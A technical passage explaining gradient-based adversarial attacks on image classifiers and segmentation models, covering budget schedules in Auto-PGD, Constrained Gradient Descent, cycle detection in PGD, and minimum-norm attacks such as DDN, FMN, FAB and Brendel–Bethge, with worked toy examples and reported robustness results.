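These are average robust accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack. Here the adaptive step lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and changing the loss lowers it by more than four. Convenience is probably the better argument for Auto-PGD, since the best constant step varied from model to model and an evaluator would have to search for it each time. Auto-PGD did worse than a constant step mainly on models where a step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that those defences make the gradients unhelpful, so very large steps do better by acting as a partly informed random search.

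### A dead end that no step size can fix

Auto-PGD's rules all govern movement inside the box. For some dead ends that isn't enough, as a made-up classifier with two pixels shows. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels in units of ε, so that the permitted box runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, and let the margin be

m = 0.5 − 0.3a − 0.2·|b − 1.15a + 0.2|.

Like the networks described earlier, the function is made of flat pieces, in this case two that meet at a crease. The original image, at (0, 0), has a margin of 0.46. Near it, the margin falls as a and b rise, so a search that follows the signs of the gradient moves toward the corner (1, 1), where the margin is 0.19 and the label is still correct. Both gradients at the corner point out of the box, so clipping cancels every further step, whatever its size.

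The other corner on the same edge, (1, −1), has a margin of −0.19, so an adversarial image exists within the budget. Lowering b from 1 raises the margin by only 0.01 before the margin starts to fall. But because of this initial rise, a gradient step to reduce the margin from (1, 1) won't lower b.

With the budget doubled and steps of 0.25, the search follows the same diagonal past (1, 1) and crosses the crease at about (1.33, 1.33). There the gradient for b changes sign, so b falls while a keeps rising, and the search ends at (2, −2) with a margin of −0.92. Clipping that point to the original budget gives (1, −1), the adversarial image that the search with the smaller budget missed.

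Random restarts would also work in this example, since nearly half of the starting points in the small box lead to the right corner. In an image with thousands of pixel values, that share could be far smaller.

Clipping can also undo the misclassification. In the larger box, the label first changes at (1.75, 1.25), where the margin is −0.14. If the search stops there and clips back to the original budget, it lands on (1, 1), the dead end it was meant to avoid. The early stage therefore has to keep raising the loss after the label changes, so that the image moves well into the wrong class before the box shrinks.

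An intermediate budget helps for the same reason. Clipping (1.75, 1.25) to a budget of 1.5 gives (1.5, 1.25), which the classifier still misclassifies, but only by 0.005. The gradient for b still points down there, so a second stage can move the image to (1.5, −1.5), and clipping that to the original budget gives (1, −1).

Sometimes no schedule can preserve the misclassification. An attack on the three-pixel classifier from the opening section needs a budget of 0.1. With ε at 0.08, a stage at 0.16 succeeds with a margin of −0.24, and a stage at 0.12 succeeds with a margin of −0.08. The final stage, at ε, cannot get the margin below 0.08 because the smallest box contains no adversarial image.

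### Three stages at 2ε, 1.5ε and ε

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, turned this idea into a schedule for L∞ attacks, which they call progressive radius reduction. Their early attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. When they raised the budget far enough, accuracy fell to zero, and they concluded that the gradients were sound and that gradient masking was not to blame. (This doesn't prove that the stuck attacks had missed anything at the smaller budget, since almost any model fails once the budget is large enough.)

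The schedule splits the iterations in the ratio 3:3:4. With 300 iterations and a final budget of 8/255, it goes as follows:

1. Run Auto-PGD for 90 iterations with a budget of 16/255.
2. Clip the result to 12/255 and run Auto-PGD from there for 90 iterations.
3. Clip again to 8/255 and run the last 120 iterations.

If the first stage raises a pixel by 14 levels, clipping reduces that change to 12 at the start of the second stage. If the change is still 12 when the second stage ends, clipping reduces it to 8 at the start of the third. A change of 5 levels stays intact throughout. Because clipping shrinks only the large changes, it alters the proportions of the perturbation as well as making it fainter, which is another way the label can revert. The last stage is the longest, so it has some time to restore the misclassification.

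The schedule needs no extra iterations, but it spends 60% of its iterations on perturbed images that exceed the final budget. If an image is easy to attack within that budget, the first two stages delay the attack unnecessarily.

### The test on segmentation models

Croce and colleagues tested the schedule on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, such as road, person or sky, instead of giving the whole image one label. The goal of the attack is to make as many of these labels wrong as possible. They had trained the network to resist attacks of up to 4/255, and the images came from Pascal VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

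They compared three ways of searching, each with 300 iterations in total: the three-stage schedule, one long run at a constant budget, and three restarts of 100 iterations each at a constant budget. They repeated the comparison with several losses, at final budgets of 8/255 and 12/255. The schedule left the fewest pixels correctly labelled in almost every case, with the largest improvements at 12/255. It also gave the lowest mean intersection over union in every comparison. This measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones, averaged over the classes.

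The design is fair because all three searches had the same number of iterations and the same choice of losses. It also answers the objection that restarts or a longer run would work just as well.

A second set of results gives a rough idea of scale, although it mixes several changes together. Croce and colleagues combined the schedule with a masked form of cross-entropy, which ignores pixels that the network already gets wrong, and compared this attack with SegPGD, an earlier attack for segmentation models. Both had 300 iterations. On the same type of network, the share of pixels still correct was:

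| Final budget | SegPGD | Schedule with masked cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| 12/255 | 45.3% | 31.5% |

The new attack differs from SegPGD in its loss, its use of Auto-PGD and its schedule, so the 14-point gap at 12/255 cannot be attributed to the schedule alone. At 8/255, the combined changes gained almost nothing with this loss.

The result may not fully carry over to image classifiers. A segmentation attack has to change at least 100,000 labels with a single perturbation, and progress on one region of the image can hinder progress on another. Croce and colleagues call this a much harder optimisation problem than attacking a classifier, where one wrong label is enough. Starting with a larger budget helps more when the search often gets stuck, so the gain for a classifier could well be smaller, particularly on images that PGD already fools in a few steps.

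### The earlier L1 version

The schedule began with attacks on image classifiers, but these limited the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes, instead of the L∞ norm. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) ran Auto-PGD with a budget of 3ε for the first 30% of the iterations, 2ε for the next 30% and ε for the last 40%. Between stages, they projected the result onto the smaller region.

They started with a larger budget for a geometric reason. An L1 budget favours perturbations that change a few pixel values a lot and leave the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, they used a budget of 12 and calculated that the steepest permitted step changes only about 25 values on average. The best perturbations therefore tend to lie on the sharp edges and corners of the permitted region, which a search may need many iterations to find. In a larger region, the same perturbations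 lie in the interior, where the search can move past them freely.

That argument is weaker for L∞. The best perturbation for a linear classifier is again at a corner, but a single sign step can reach it. The case for the L∞ schedule therefore depends on the other argument, that a larger box contains paths around obstacles.

Projection is also simpler under L∞. Earlier L1 attacks projected the image onto the L1 ball and then clipped it to valid pixel values. Croce and Hein proved that this can leave part of the perturbation budget unused, and they replaced it with an exact projection. Under L∞, the budget and the valid pixel range limit each pixel separately, so clipping to one and then the other gives the exact projection.

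They compared the versions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two robust classifiers, with 100 iterations per attack. Auto-PGD at a constant budget beat the earlier L1 forms of PGD, and the three-stage schedule improved on it further. Only the last 40 iterations of the schedule produce permitted images, but it overtook the other attacks within a few of them. They then used the schedule in all their main comparisons, where the attack left the lowest robust accuracy on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models. Those comparisons are with different algorithms, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the schedule itself.

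The L1 experiments used classifiers and the L∞ experiments used segmentation models, so neither set measures what the L∞ schedule would add to an attack on a classifier.

### Paying for the excess instead of clipping it

Constrained Gradient Descent comes closer to that case, since it attacks image classifiers under L∞ and lets the search leave the box. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, objected to clipping because the gradient takes no account of it. The gradient may ask for changes that the next clip throws away, while a successful perturbation inside the box lies in another direction. Their attack puts the limit into the objective:

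minimise w · C(x′) + (1 − w) · Σᵢ rᵢ²,

where x′ is the altered image, C measures how far it is from the target class, and rᵢ is the distance by which pixel i lies outside its permitted range. The weight w is between 0 and 1.

The penalty resembles Carlini and Wagner's, except that it squares the excess, so its pull grows with the excess. It pulls a pixel four levels outside four times as hard as a pixel one level outside. It has almost no pull on a pixel that is barely outside, so the penalty alone may leave many small violations.

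The attack begins from a random perturbation and moves every pixel by ε along the gradient. It then optimises the combined objective with Adam, which uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. At first the image can move well outside the box. Lin and colleagues found that it could get stuck with most pixels inside and a few far outside, so they added a threshold above the budget. Whenever the image crosses this threshold, the attack halves w, which strengthens the pull back towards the box. Later in the run, the attack lowers the threshold towards the budget every 15 iterations.

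At every iteration, the attack also copies the image, rounds the copy to whole brightness levels, clips it to the box and checks its label. If the copy has the target label, the attack has succeeded and can stop. Otherwise, the search continues from the unclipped image, so clipping never undoes its progress. In the three-stage schedule, by contrast, each stage must start from the clipped image.

Lin and colleagues ran all attacks for 100 iterations against adversarially trained models, seven for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. When both attacks used the same loss, Constrained Gradient Descent found on average 0.3–1.3% more targeted adversarial examples than Auto-PGD. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it found more in 139 of 140 sets of 10,000 attempts. Its advantage was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of dataset, model and budget, after correction for the number of tests.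 It also took 11–19% less time.

The paper also reports gains of up to 13.6% on ImageNet over Auto-PGD with older losses, but these include the benefit of a new loss that Lin and colleagues designed. The 0.3–1.3% figure is the relevant one for how the search handles the budget, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the two attacks also use gradients differently and Lin and colleagues tuned the starting threshold for each defence. They used 1.5ε beyond the budget for most models, 5ε for one CIFAR-10 model and 8ε for the ImageNet models. Auto-PGD ran without such tuning, which may explain some of its deficit.

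An untargeted version also beat Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, winning 28 of 35 sets at a budget of 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and all 35 at 16/255. In the segmentation results, too, the schedule gained most at the larger budget. A search confined to a small box may have fewer alternative routes to miss, though neither paper tests this.

Every attack in the targeted comparison fooled the model on some images where all the others failed. An evaluator with enough compute therefore has reason to run Constrained Gradient Descent as well as Auto-PGD.

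### Stopping when the search repeats itself

An attack that spends iterations outside the perturbation budget has fewer left inside it, so it helps to know which iterations achieve nothing. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that plain PGD often wastes most of its iterations. Its next step depends only on the current image, so if it returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same steps until the iterations run out.

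Suppose one pixel is at the limit and the best value for another is a change of 0.3ε. With steps of ε/4 from zero, the second pixel's change goes to 0.25ε, then 0.5ε, then back to 0.25ε, and keeps alternating between the two. Doldo and colleagues think something similar happens when the nearest adversarial image lies just outside the box, with the gradient still pointing toward that image and the search moving from side to side along the boundary.

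Their method stores a hash of each perturbation and stops the attack when a hash recurs. This works only with a constant step size and no momentum. In Auto-PGD, each update also depends on the previous update and the current step size, so returning to the same perturbed image may not produce the same next image.

They tested 12 robust models with up to 1,000 iterations per image, and robust accuracy was identical with and without the check. The check removed about 90% of the iterations on four of five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth. On three CIFAR-10 models it removed between 46% and 96%. On two of four CIFAR-100 models it removed more than 95%, but on the other two it removed less than 2%, because the search on those models rarely repeated itself within 1,000 iterations. PGD already stopped once it had fooled the model, so these savings come from images on which it would have failed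 anyway. With a limit of 100 iterations, which is closer to common practice, the check still removed 20–60% of the iterations on several models.

When PGD succeeded, it took a median of three iterations on 11 of the models and two on the other. It therefore seems sensible to run plain PGD first and to use more elaborate methods, such as a three-stage schedule, only on the images where it fails.

Once a run starts to cycle, continuing it produces no new images, but an adversarial image may still exist. On the two-pixel classifier, PGD reaches (1, 1) and stays there, so the check stops the run immediately, although there is an adversarial image at (1, −1). Doldo and colleagues tried using the saved iterations for random restarts at the same budget, which lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on seven CIFAR models. They did not try restarting from a larger budget, which would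 be a natural alternative.

They also argue that plain PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD. In their tests with 500 iterations, plain PGD left lower robust accuracy on five of the seven CIFAR models, by as much as 11 points. One of those results is doubtful. For a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, at a budget of 8/255, they report 69.4% robust accuracy under five 100-iteration runs of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but Croce and Hein had reported 61.7% after a single such run. Extra restarts shouldn't make an attack eight points weaker, so the newer runs were probably set up incorrectly. Plain PGD reached 62.0%, close to the older Auto-PGD figure. The savings from cycle detection don't depend on this comparison.

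### Recomputing only what has changed

Even an iteration that makes progress repeats much of the previous one's work. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) measured how much each network layer's output changed between consecutive attack steps. On CIFAR-10, with the common ResNet-18 network, the outputs became very similar after a few iterations. They changed less in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one, and some layers stabilized faster than others.

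Their attack, Spiking-PGD, uses this to skip calculations. For a linear layer A with input aₜ at step t, the output is

A(aₜ) = A(aₜ₋₁) + A(aₜ − aₜ₋₁).

The first term is already known from the previous step. If the input has changed by less than a set proportion, the attack drops the second term and reuses the old output. The reused output doesn't depend on the current image, so it passes no gradient to the image during backpropagation. Hou and colleagues therefore substitute an artificial gradient.

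The usual way to save computation is to run fewer iterations, which means computing every layer up to some step and none after it. Layer-by-layer skipping allows this pattern and many others, so its best pattern is at least as good as the best stopping point. Hou and colleagues prove this, but finding the best pattern would take far more computation than the attack. They instead use a shortcut, skipping small changes, which has no such guarantee.

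In their experiments, Spiking-PGD was stronger than existing attacks that used the same amount of computation. In adversarial training, it gave comparable results with 30% of the original computation. The method changes how PGD computes each step but not the budget, so in principle it could also reduce the computation needed for the early stages of a shrinking schedule. However, those stages take larger steps, and layer outputs may change too much between steps for the attack to skip much computation.

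## Adjusting the budget at every step

The schedules described so far change the budget only between stages, each of which may last dozens of iterations. Some attacks instead check the predicted label after every gradient step, and lower ε if the image is misclassified or raise it if not. PDPGD adjusts the weight on its constraint in much the same way, but these attacks adjust the budget itself. One run estimates the smallest successful budget for each image, and these estimates can be used to estimate robust accuracy at every budget.

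### Binary search

The simplest way to choose the budget from an attack's results is to put a binary search around a fixed-budget attack. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) did this with Auto-PGD in *HO-FMN*. For each image, they searched budgets from 0 to 32/255, starting at the midpoint, 16/255. The search moved to the lower half of the interval if the attack succeeded and to the upper half if it failed.

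Five runs narrow the interval to a single brightness level, and each further run halves it again. Each run is a complete attack, so five runs of 100 iterations take 500 forward and 500 backward passes through the network for each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, allowed ten search steps within a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes combined. If the passes are shared evenly, each budget gets 100 iterations.

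Mura and colleagues timed their search on 128 CIFAR-10 images. The five runs took 18 to 20 seconds, depending on the loss. The median successful budget was 0.062 after the first run, stayed there for two more, fell to 0.054 on the fourth and did not improve on the fifth. A minimum between 13/255 and 14/255 would produce this pattern: the search succeeds at 16, fails at 8 and 12, succeeds at 14 and fails at 13. Their own attack, which adjusts ε at every step, reached a median of 0.053 in about five seconds. The difference of 0.001 is a quarter of a brightness level, finer than the binary search could resolve, so the gain here is in speed. (The five seconds leave out the time spent tuning the attack beforehand, which was much longer.)

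Binary search also depends on the attack giving the correct result at every budget tested. Suppose the smallest perturbation that changes an image's classification is 10/255, but the attack stalls and fails at a budget of 16/255. The search then moves to the upper half of the interval and never tries a budget below 16/255 again.

### The rule from Decoupled Direction and Norm

The per-step rule comes from a 2019 attack that works only with the L2 norm. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues introduced the attack in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* to avoid searching for the constant c in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. On MNIST, they found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, so no single value suited every image.

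Their attack, DDN for short, has no c. It takes a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy and then rescales the whole perturbation to have an L2 norm of exactly ε. The gradient thus decides the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule decides its length:

ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the image is misclassified,

ε ← (1 + γ)ε if it is not.

The attack starts with ε = 1 and keeps γ at 0.05. Rony and colleagues chose 5% so that 100 steps would be enough to reach the smallest change an image file can store. Changing one pixel value by one brightness level gives an L2 norm of 1/255. Because of rounding, the attack only needs to get below 1.5/255, or 0.0059, which is almost exactly 0.95¹⁰⁰.

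On MNIST, 100 iterations of DDN gave a mean L2 perturbation of 1.46. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 1.40, but it needed about 54,000 gradient computations. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than ten minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours. DDN also found smaller perturbations on average (0.38 against 0.47). It failed on 0.4% of the photographs, but running it for 300 iterations removed those failures.

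The rule for ε carries over to L∞ easily, but the rescaling does not. If two pixels have changed by 0.12 and 0.03 and the new budget is 0.10, rescaling gives 0.10 and 0.025, which weakens a change that was already well within the limit. Clipping reduces the first change to 0.10 and leaves the second at 0.03. Rescaling also enlarges any perturbation smaller than the budget, whether or not a larger one would help.

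### Fast Minimum-Norm, line by line

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, replaced the rescaling with projection and extended the method to other norms, including L∞. Their attack, FMN, uses the margin m as its loss. It begins at the original image with δ = 0. The norm of the best perturbation so far, δ*, starts at infinity, so that the first success always counts as an improvement. Each of the K steps then goes as follows under L∞:

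1. Compute the margin m and its gradient g at the current image.
2. Look up the current rate γ and step size α, which both shrink during the run.
3. Update the budget (the ε-step):
   - if m ≥ 0 and no step has succeeded yet, set ε = ‖δ‖∞ + m/‖g‖₁;
   - if m ≥ 0 but an earlier step succeeded, multiply ε by 1 + γ;
   - if m < 0, save δ as δ* if it is the smallest success so far, and set ε to (1 − γ)ε or ‖δ*‖∞, whichever is smaller.
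4. Update the perturbation (the δ-step): δ ← δ − α · g/‖g‖₂.
5. Clip every change to the range from −ε to ε, and then every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.

At the end, the attack returns x + δ*.

The first formula in the ε-step is the margin rule for a linear classifier, applied at the search's current point, so the attack doesn't need to guess a starting budget. On the three-pixel classifier, it immediately gives the true minimum, 0.1. At that point the margin is exactly zero, which the algorithm counts as a failure, so in exact arithmetic the search would stay on the boundary forever. Mura and colleagues later dropped the estimate and set ε to infinity at the start, so the first steps are limited only by the valid pixel range. In their preliminary tests, the estimate sped up the early steps but hardly changed the final result.

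Once the attack has succeeded, a failure probably means that ε is only slightly too small, so a small percentage increase is enough. The comparison with ‖δ*‖∞ matters after a run of failures. If the best success is at 0.103 and ε has risen to 0.12 by the next success, a 5% cut would only lower ε to 0.114, where another success would be no improvement, so the attack sets ε to 0.103 instead.

The δ-step scales the gradient to a fixed L2 length, which is unusual for an L∞ attack. If the gradient had the same size at all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, a step of length 1 would move each value by only 1/√3072, or 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 for L∞. Even at 10, the average movement would be around 0.18, several times a typical CIFAR-10 budget, so clipping takes most pixels to the edge of the box. This makes the early steps close to sign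 steps, which Mura and colleagues use directly.

The first estimate can also keep the search from getting stuck. On the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, a search confined to the fixed budget gets stuck at the corner (1, 1). FMN's estimate at the original image is 0.46/0.27, or 1.70 times that budget. With sign steps of 0.25, the search follows the diagonal past the crease and first succeeds at 1.56. The second pixel keeps falling while ε shrinks by 5% a step, and the perturbation approaches the true minimum, (0.74, −0.74). FMN sets the larger starting budget without anyone choosing it in advance, but it does so from a bad approximation, and on another classifier the estimate could just as well be too small to help.

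### Why the rate has to shrink

Suppose an attack succeeds whenever ε is above 0.1 and fails below it. If ε starts at 0.12 and changes at a constant rate of 5% per step, it falls to 0.114, 0.108 and 0.103. The attack fails at the next value, 0.098, so ε rises to 0.103 again, and the attack fails again after the following cut.

A failure followed by a success multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. Rony and colleagues noted this slow drift, which multiplies ε by 1 − γ² every two steps. The drift helps a little, because each successful perturbation is 0.25% smaller than the one before. But ε never settles, because once the upper value also drifts below 0.1, the attack fails twice in a row, ε jumps to about 0.105, and the cycle begins again.

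FMN avoids this by shrinking the rate along a cosine curve:

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where k is the current step, γ₀ the initial rate and γ_K the final one. The rate falls slowly at first, fastest halfway through and slowly again at the end. The step size α follows the same curve. Pintor and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with γ starting at 0.05 or 0.3 and ending at 0.0001. Here is the same example over 20 steps, with a constant rate of 5% and with a rate that falls from 5% to 0.01%:

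| Step | ε, constant rate | ε, shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0977 (fails) | 0.0987 (fails) |
| 5 | 0.1026 | 0.1029 |
| 10 | 0.0970 (fails) | 0.0994 (fails) |
| 11 | 0.1019 | 0.1015 |
| 16 | 0.0963 (fails) | 0.0998 (fails) |
| 17 | 0.1011 | 0.1000 |
| Best success in 20 steps | 0.1008 | 0.1000 |

Both runs happen to end on a failure, so this kind of attack must return its best image rather than its last. Cinà and colleagues found that many implementations return only the last image, and their benchmark records the best one seen during the run.

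The example makes both versions look better than they are by assuming that the attack finds an adversarial image immediately whenever the box contains one. In practice, δ needs time to adapt to each new budget, which is another reason to make the late changes small. But if the rate shrinks too early, ε may not get as low as it could. Over the 20 steps above, even success at every step would lower ε by only 38%, so a start at 0.2 could not have reached 0.1. This is hardly a problem with 1,000 steps.

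### Attacks that travel along the boundary

Two earlier attacks also look for the smallest perturbation in a single run, but without a budget. They stay close to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes, and move along it towards the original image.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) builds the first of these, FAB, on DeepFool. Like DeepFool, FAB starts at the original image, treats the boundary with each wrong class as flat, and picks the nearest by the margin rule. DeepFool then moves to the point on that flat boundary closest to the current image, which does nothing to keep it near the original. FAB finds both that point and the point closest to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly to make sure it crosses the boundary. If the new image is misclassified,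 FAB saves it when it is the closest to the original so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original, and repeats. At the end, it uses three extra forward passes to search the line between the best image and the original.

On the three-pixel classifier, with the 5% overshoot that Croce and Hein used for small images, the first iteration produces a perturbation of size 0.105. The step back reduces it to 0.0945, and the final search would find 0.1.

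In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduce the Brendel–Bethge attack, which begins with an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of another class. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line between the two images finds the boundary. Each later step solves a small optimisation problem to get as close as possible to the original while staying on the boundary (treated as flat), within the valid pixel range and within a set distance of the current image. Brendel and colleagues reason that gradients are most reliable near the boundary, whereas a search that begins at the original image may first have to cross a region where they are useless. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, proposed a related attack that reaches the boundary quickly and then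 reduces the perturbation along it.

Each step takes longer in both boundary attacks than in FMN. FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, where PGD needs one of each, and it also has to solve two projection problems. In its standard form it needs the gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore added a version that targets one wrong class at a time, so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of classes. Brendel and colleagues say that solving their optimisation problem adds little to the running time of an attack like PGD, but Pintor and colleagues measured a larger difference. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average query took 25 milliseconds with FMN, 61 with Brendel–Bethge and 85 with FAB.

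Both attacks compared well with PGD under L∞, though not uniformly. Croce and Hein averaged robust accuracy over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each. With 100 restarts, the average was 45.5% under FAB and 46.1% under PGD, but at its worst FAB fell 17.1 points short of the best attack, compared with 10.7 for PGD. PGD was slightly stronger on Restricted ImageNet. FAB's main advantage was again that one run covers every budget. On CIFAR-10 that run took 12,093 seconds, while PGD took 31,900 seconds for five budgets.

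Brendel and colleagues compared accuracy at one budget per model, chosen so that the best attack left roughly half of the images correctly classified. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 49.1% under their attack and 60.1% under PGD. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, it was nearly the same under both, at 57.0% and 57.1%. The largest gap, 37.0% against 51.0%, was on an undefended ImageNet network. The budget there was 0.0006, about a seventh of a brightness level, so rounding pixels to whole levels would erase the perturbation.

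### How FMN compared

Pintor and colleagues ran all three attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset, four MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. They allowed 1,000 queries per run, counting each forward pass as one query. FMN ran for 1,000 steps, Brendel–Bethge for 1,000 and FAB for 500. In one comparison they ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result for that image. In the other, they used a single setting for the whole dataset. The figures are median L∞ perturbations for untargeted attacks, so lower is stronger:

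| Network | FAB, best per image | Brendel–Bethge, best per image | FMN, best per image | FAB, one setting | Brendel–Bethge, one setting | FMN, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.140 |
| MNIST, trained on L∞ attacks | 0.337 | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.365 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| MNIST, trained on L2 attacks | 0.233 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.248 | 0.243 | 0.233 |
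| MNIST, trained for provable robustness | 0.421 | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.900 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ attacks with extra data | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

FMN and Brendel–Bethge are practically tied when each attack uses its best setting for each image. When each uses one setting for all images, FMN has the smallest median perturbation on six of the seven networks, and on CIFAR-10 it leads Brendel–Bethge by 1.3 to 3 brightness levels. The single-setting comparison is more useful because an evaluator will rarely run an attack a dozen times on every image to find its best setting.

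The exception is the MNIST network trained on L∞ attacks, where Brendel–Bethge beats FMN on both untargeted and targeted attacks. The gap is clearer on targeted attacks, at 0.355 against 0.389 with the best setting per image. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images slow FMN's first steps, which would support starting on the far side of the boundary. FMN can also start there, by using a ten-step binary search from an image of another class, and their experiments included such runs. The remaining gap suggests that the starting point is not the whole explanation.

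FMN came within 10% of its final median after 5 to 22 queries, depending on the network, compared with 5 to 24 for Brendel–Bethge and 11 to 54 for FAB. Much of the 1,000-query allowance therefore goes to the last few percent of improvement, and a restart may be a better use of those queries.

In a separate test on ImageNet, FMN fooled a ResNet-18 on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%. Both attacks fooled a VGG16 on 49.0%. The L∞ budget was 0.0004, a tenth of a brightness level, so rounding would erase these perturbations too.

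### What tuning added

FMN uses a fixed loss, optimiser and step schedule. Mura and colleagues made each of these interchangeable and searched for the best combination for each model. They tried three losses: cross-entropy, the margin, and DLR, a version of the margin divided by the spread of the logits. They combined each loss with one of two adaptive optimisers, Adam and AdaMax, or with plain gradient descent under one of two step schedules, which gave 12 combinations. One schedule was the cosine curve, and the other cut the step when an image's loss stopped improving.

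For each combination they ran 32 trials. The first eight used spread-out random settings. After that, a statistical model fitted to the earlier trials predicted which settings were likely to give a small median perturbation, and the next trial tested one of them. They then attacked 1,000 fresh images with the best combinations. These are robust accuracies at 8/255 for nine robust CIFAR-10 models and at 4/255 for three ImageNet models. The Auto-PGD column takes the better of two losses for each model:

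| Model | Original FMN | Auto-PGD | Top-ranked tuned FMN | Best of three tuned FMNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 74.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 71.6% | 68.7% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 70.4% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 68.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 67.9% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 | 66.4% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 | 67.2% | 64.7% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
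| CIFAR-10, 8 | 63.9% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 1 | 61.9% | 60.8% | 59.7% | – |
| ImageNet, 2 | 61.9% | 60.5% | 60.0% | – |
| ImageNet, 3 | 61.4% | 59.4% | 58.8% | – |

Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points compared with the original FMN. Some of that difference may reflect a weak baseline, because Mura and colleagues ran the original with an initial step size of 1, while the smallest value Pintor and colleagues had tried for L∞ on CIFAR-10 was 10.

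The comparison with Auto-PGD is closer than the paper suggests. Mura and colleagues report that their attack beat Auto-PGD on all but two of the CIFAR-10 models, but they count the best of three tuned attacks, picked after seeing the test results. The top-ranked attack alone won on four models, tied on one and lost on four. Several of these differences were only one or two images in a thousand. On ImageNet, it won on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Matching Auto-PGD at the budget chosen for Auto-PGD is still a good result, because the same run of the attack also covers every other budget.

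Tuning a single combination took 263 seconds on a batch of 128 images, so tuning all 12 would take close to an hour, and the search has to be repeated for every new model. An evaluator may be able to save time by starting with gradient descent, the cosine schedule and the DLR loss, and tuning only the step size. That combination came first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 models and in the top three on the others.

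### Auto-PGD with a moving radius

Since Auto-PGD was already one of the strongest fixed-budget attacks, Scionis and colleagues gave it FMN's treatment of the budget in July 2026. Their version, APGDmin, keeps Auto-PGD's sign steps and momentum under L∞, but gives each image its own radius ε, which changes as the attack runs:

1. A first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, of the same kind as FMN's, sets the starting radius.
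2. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far. After a failure, it grows.
3. The rate of these changes follows a cosine decay.
4. Whenever the radius changes from εₜ to εₜ₊₁, the step size is multiplied by εₜ₊₁/εₜ.
5. At checkpoints, the attack may halve its step size and restart from the best adversarial image.

The fourth rule is needed because Auto-PGD's first steps are as wide as the box. If the radius fell from 8 levels to 4 and the step stayed at 16, the step would be twice as wide as the new box. Scaling the step with the radius keeps it at the same fraction of the box, so it shrinks relative to the box only when a checkpoint triggers a reduction.

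The fifth rule changes which image the attack returns to at its checkpoints. Auto-PGD returns to the image with the highest loss, which suits an attack with a fixed budget. That image may lie deep inside the wrong class and far from the original, so APGDmin returns to the smallest successful perturbation instead.

Scionis and colleagues added APGDmin to a pool of attacks from which they built ensembles, and their L∞ ensembles use it alongside FMN. Their main results are for the ensembles, so these results don't show how much the moving radius improves on a binary search with ordinary Auto-PGD.

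### An upper bound on the true minimum

The norm of the perturbation that a minimum-norm attack returns is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since failing at smaller budgets doesn't prove that no smaller adversarial perturbation exists. The curve of robust accuracy against budget that one run produces is likewise an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy at every budget.

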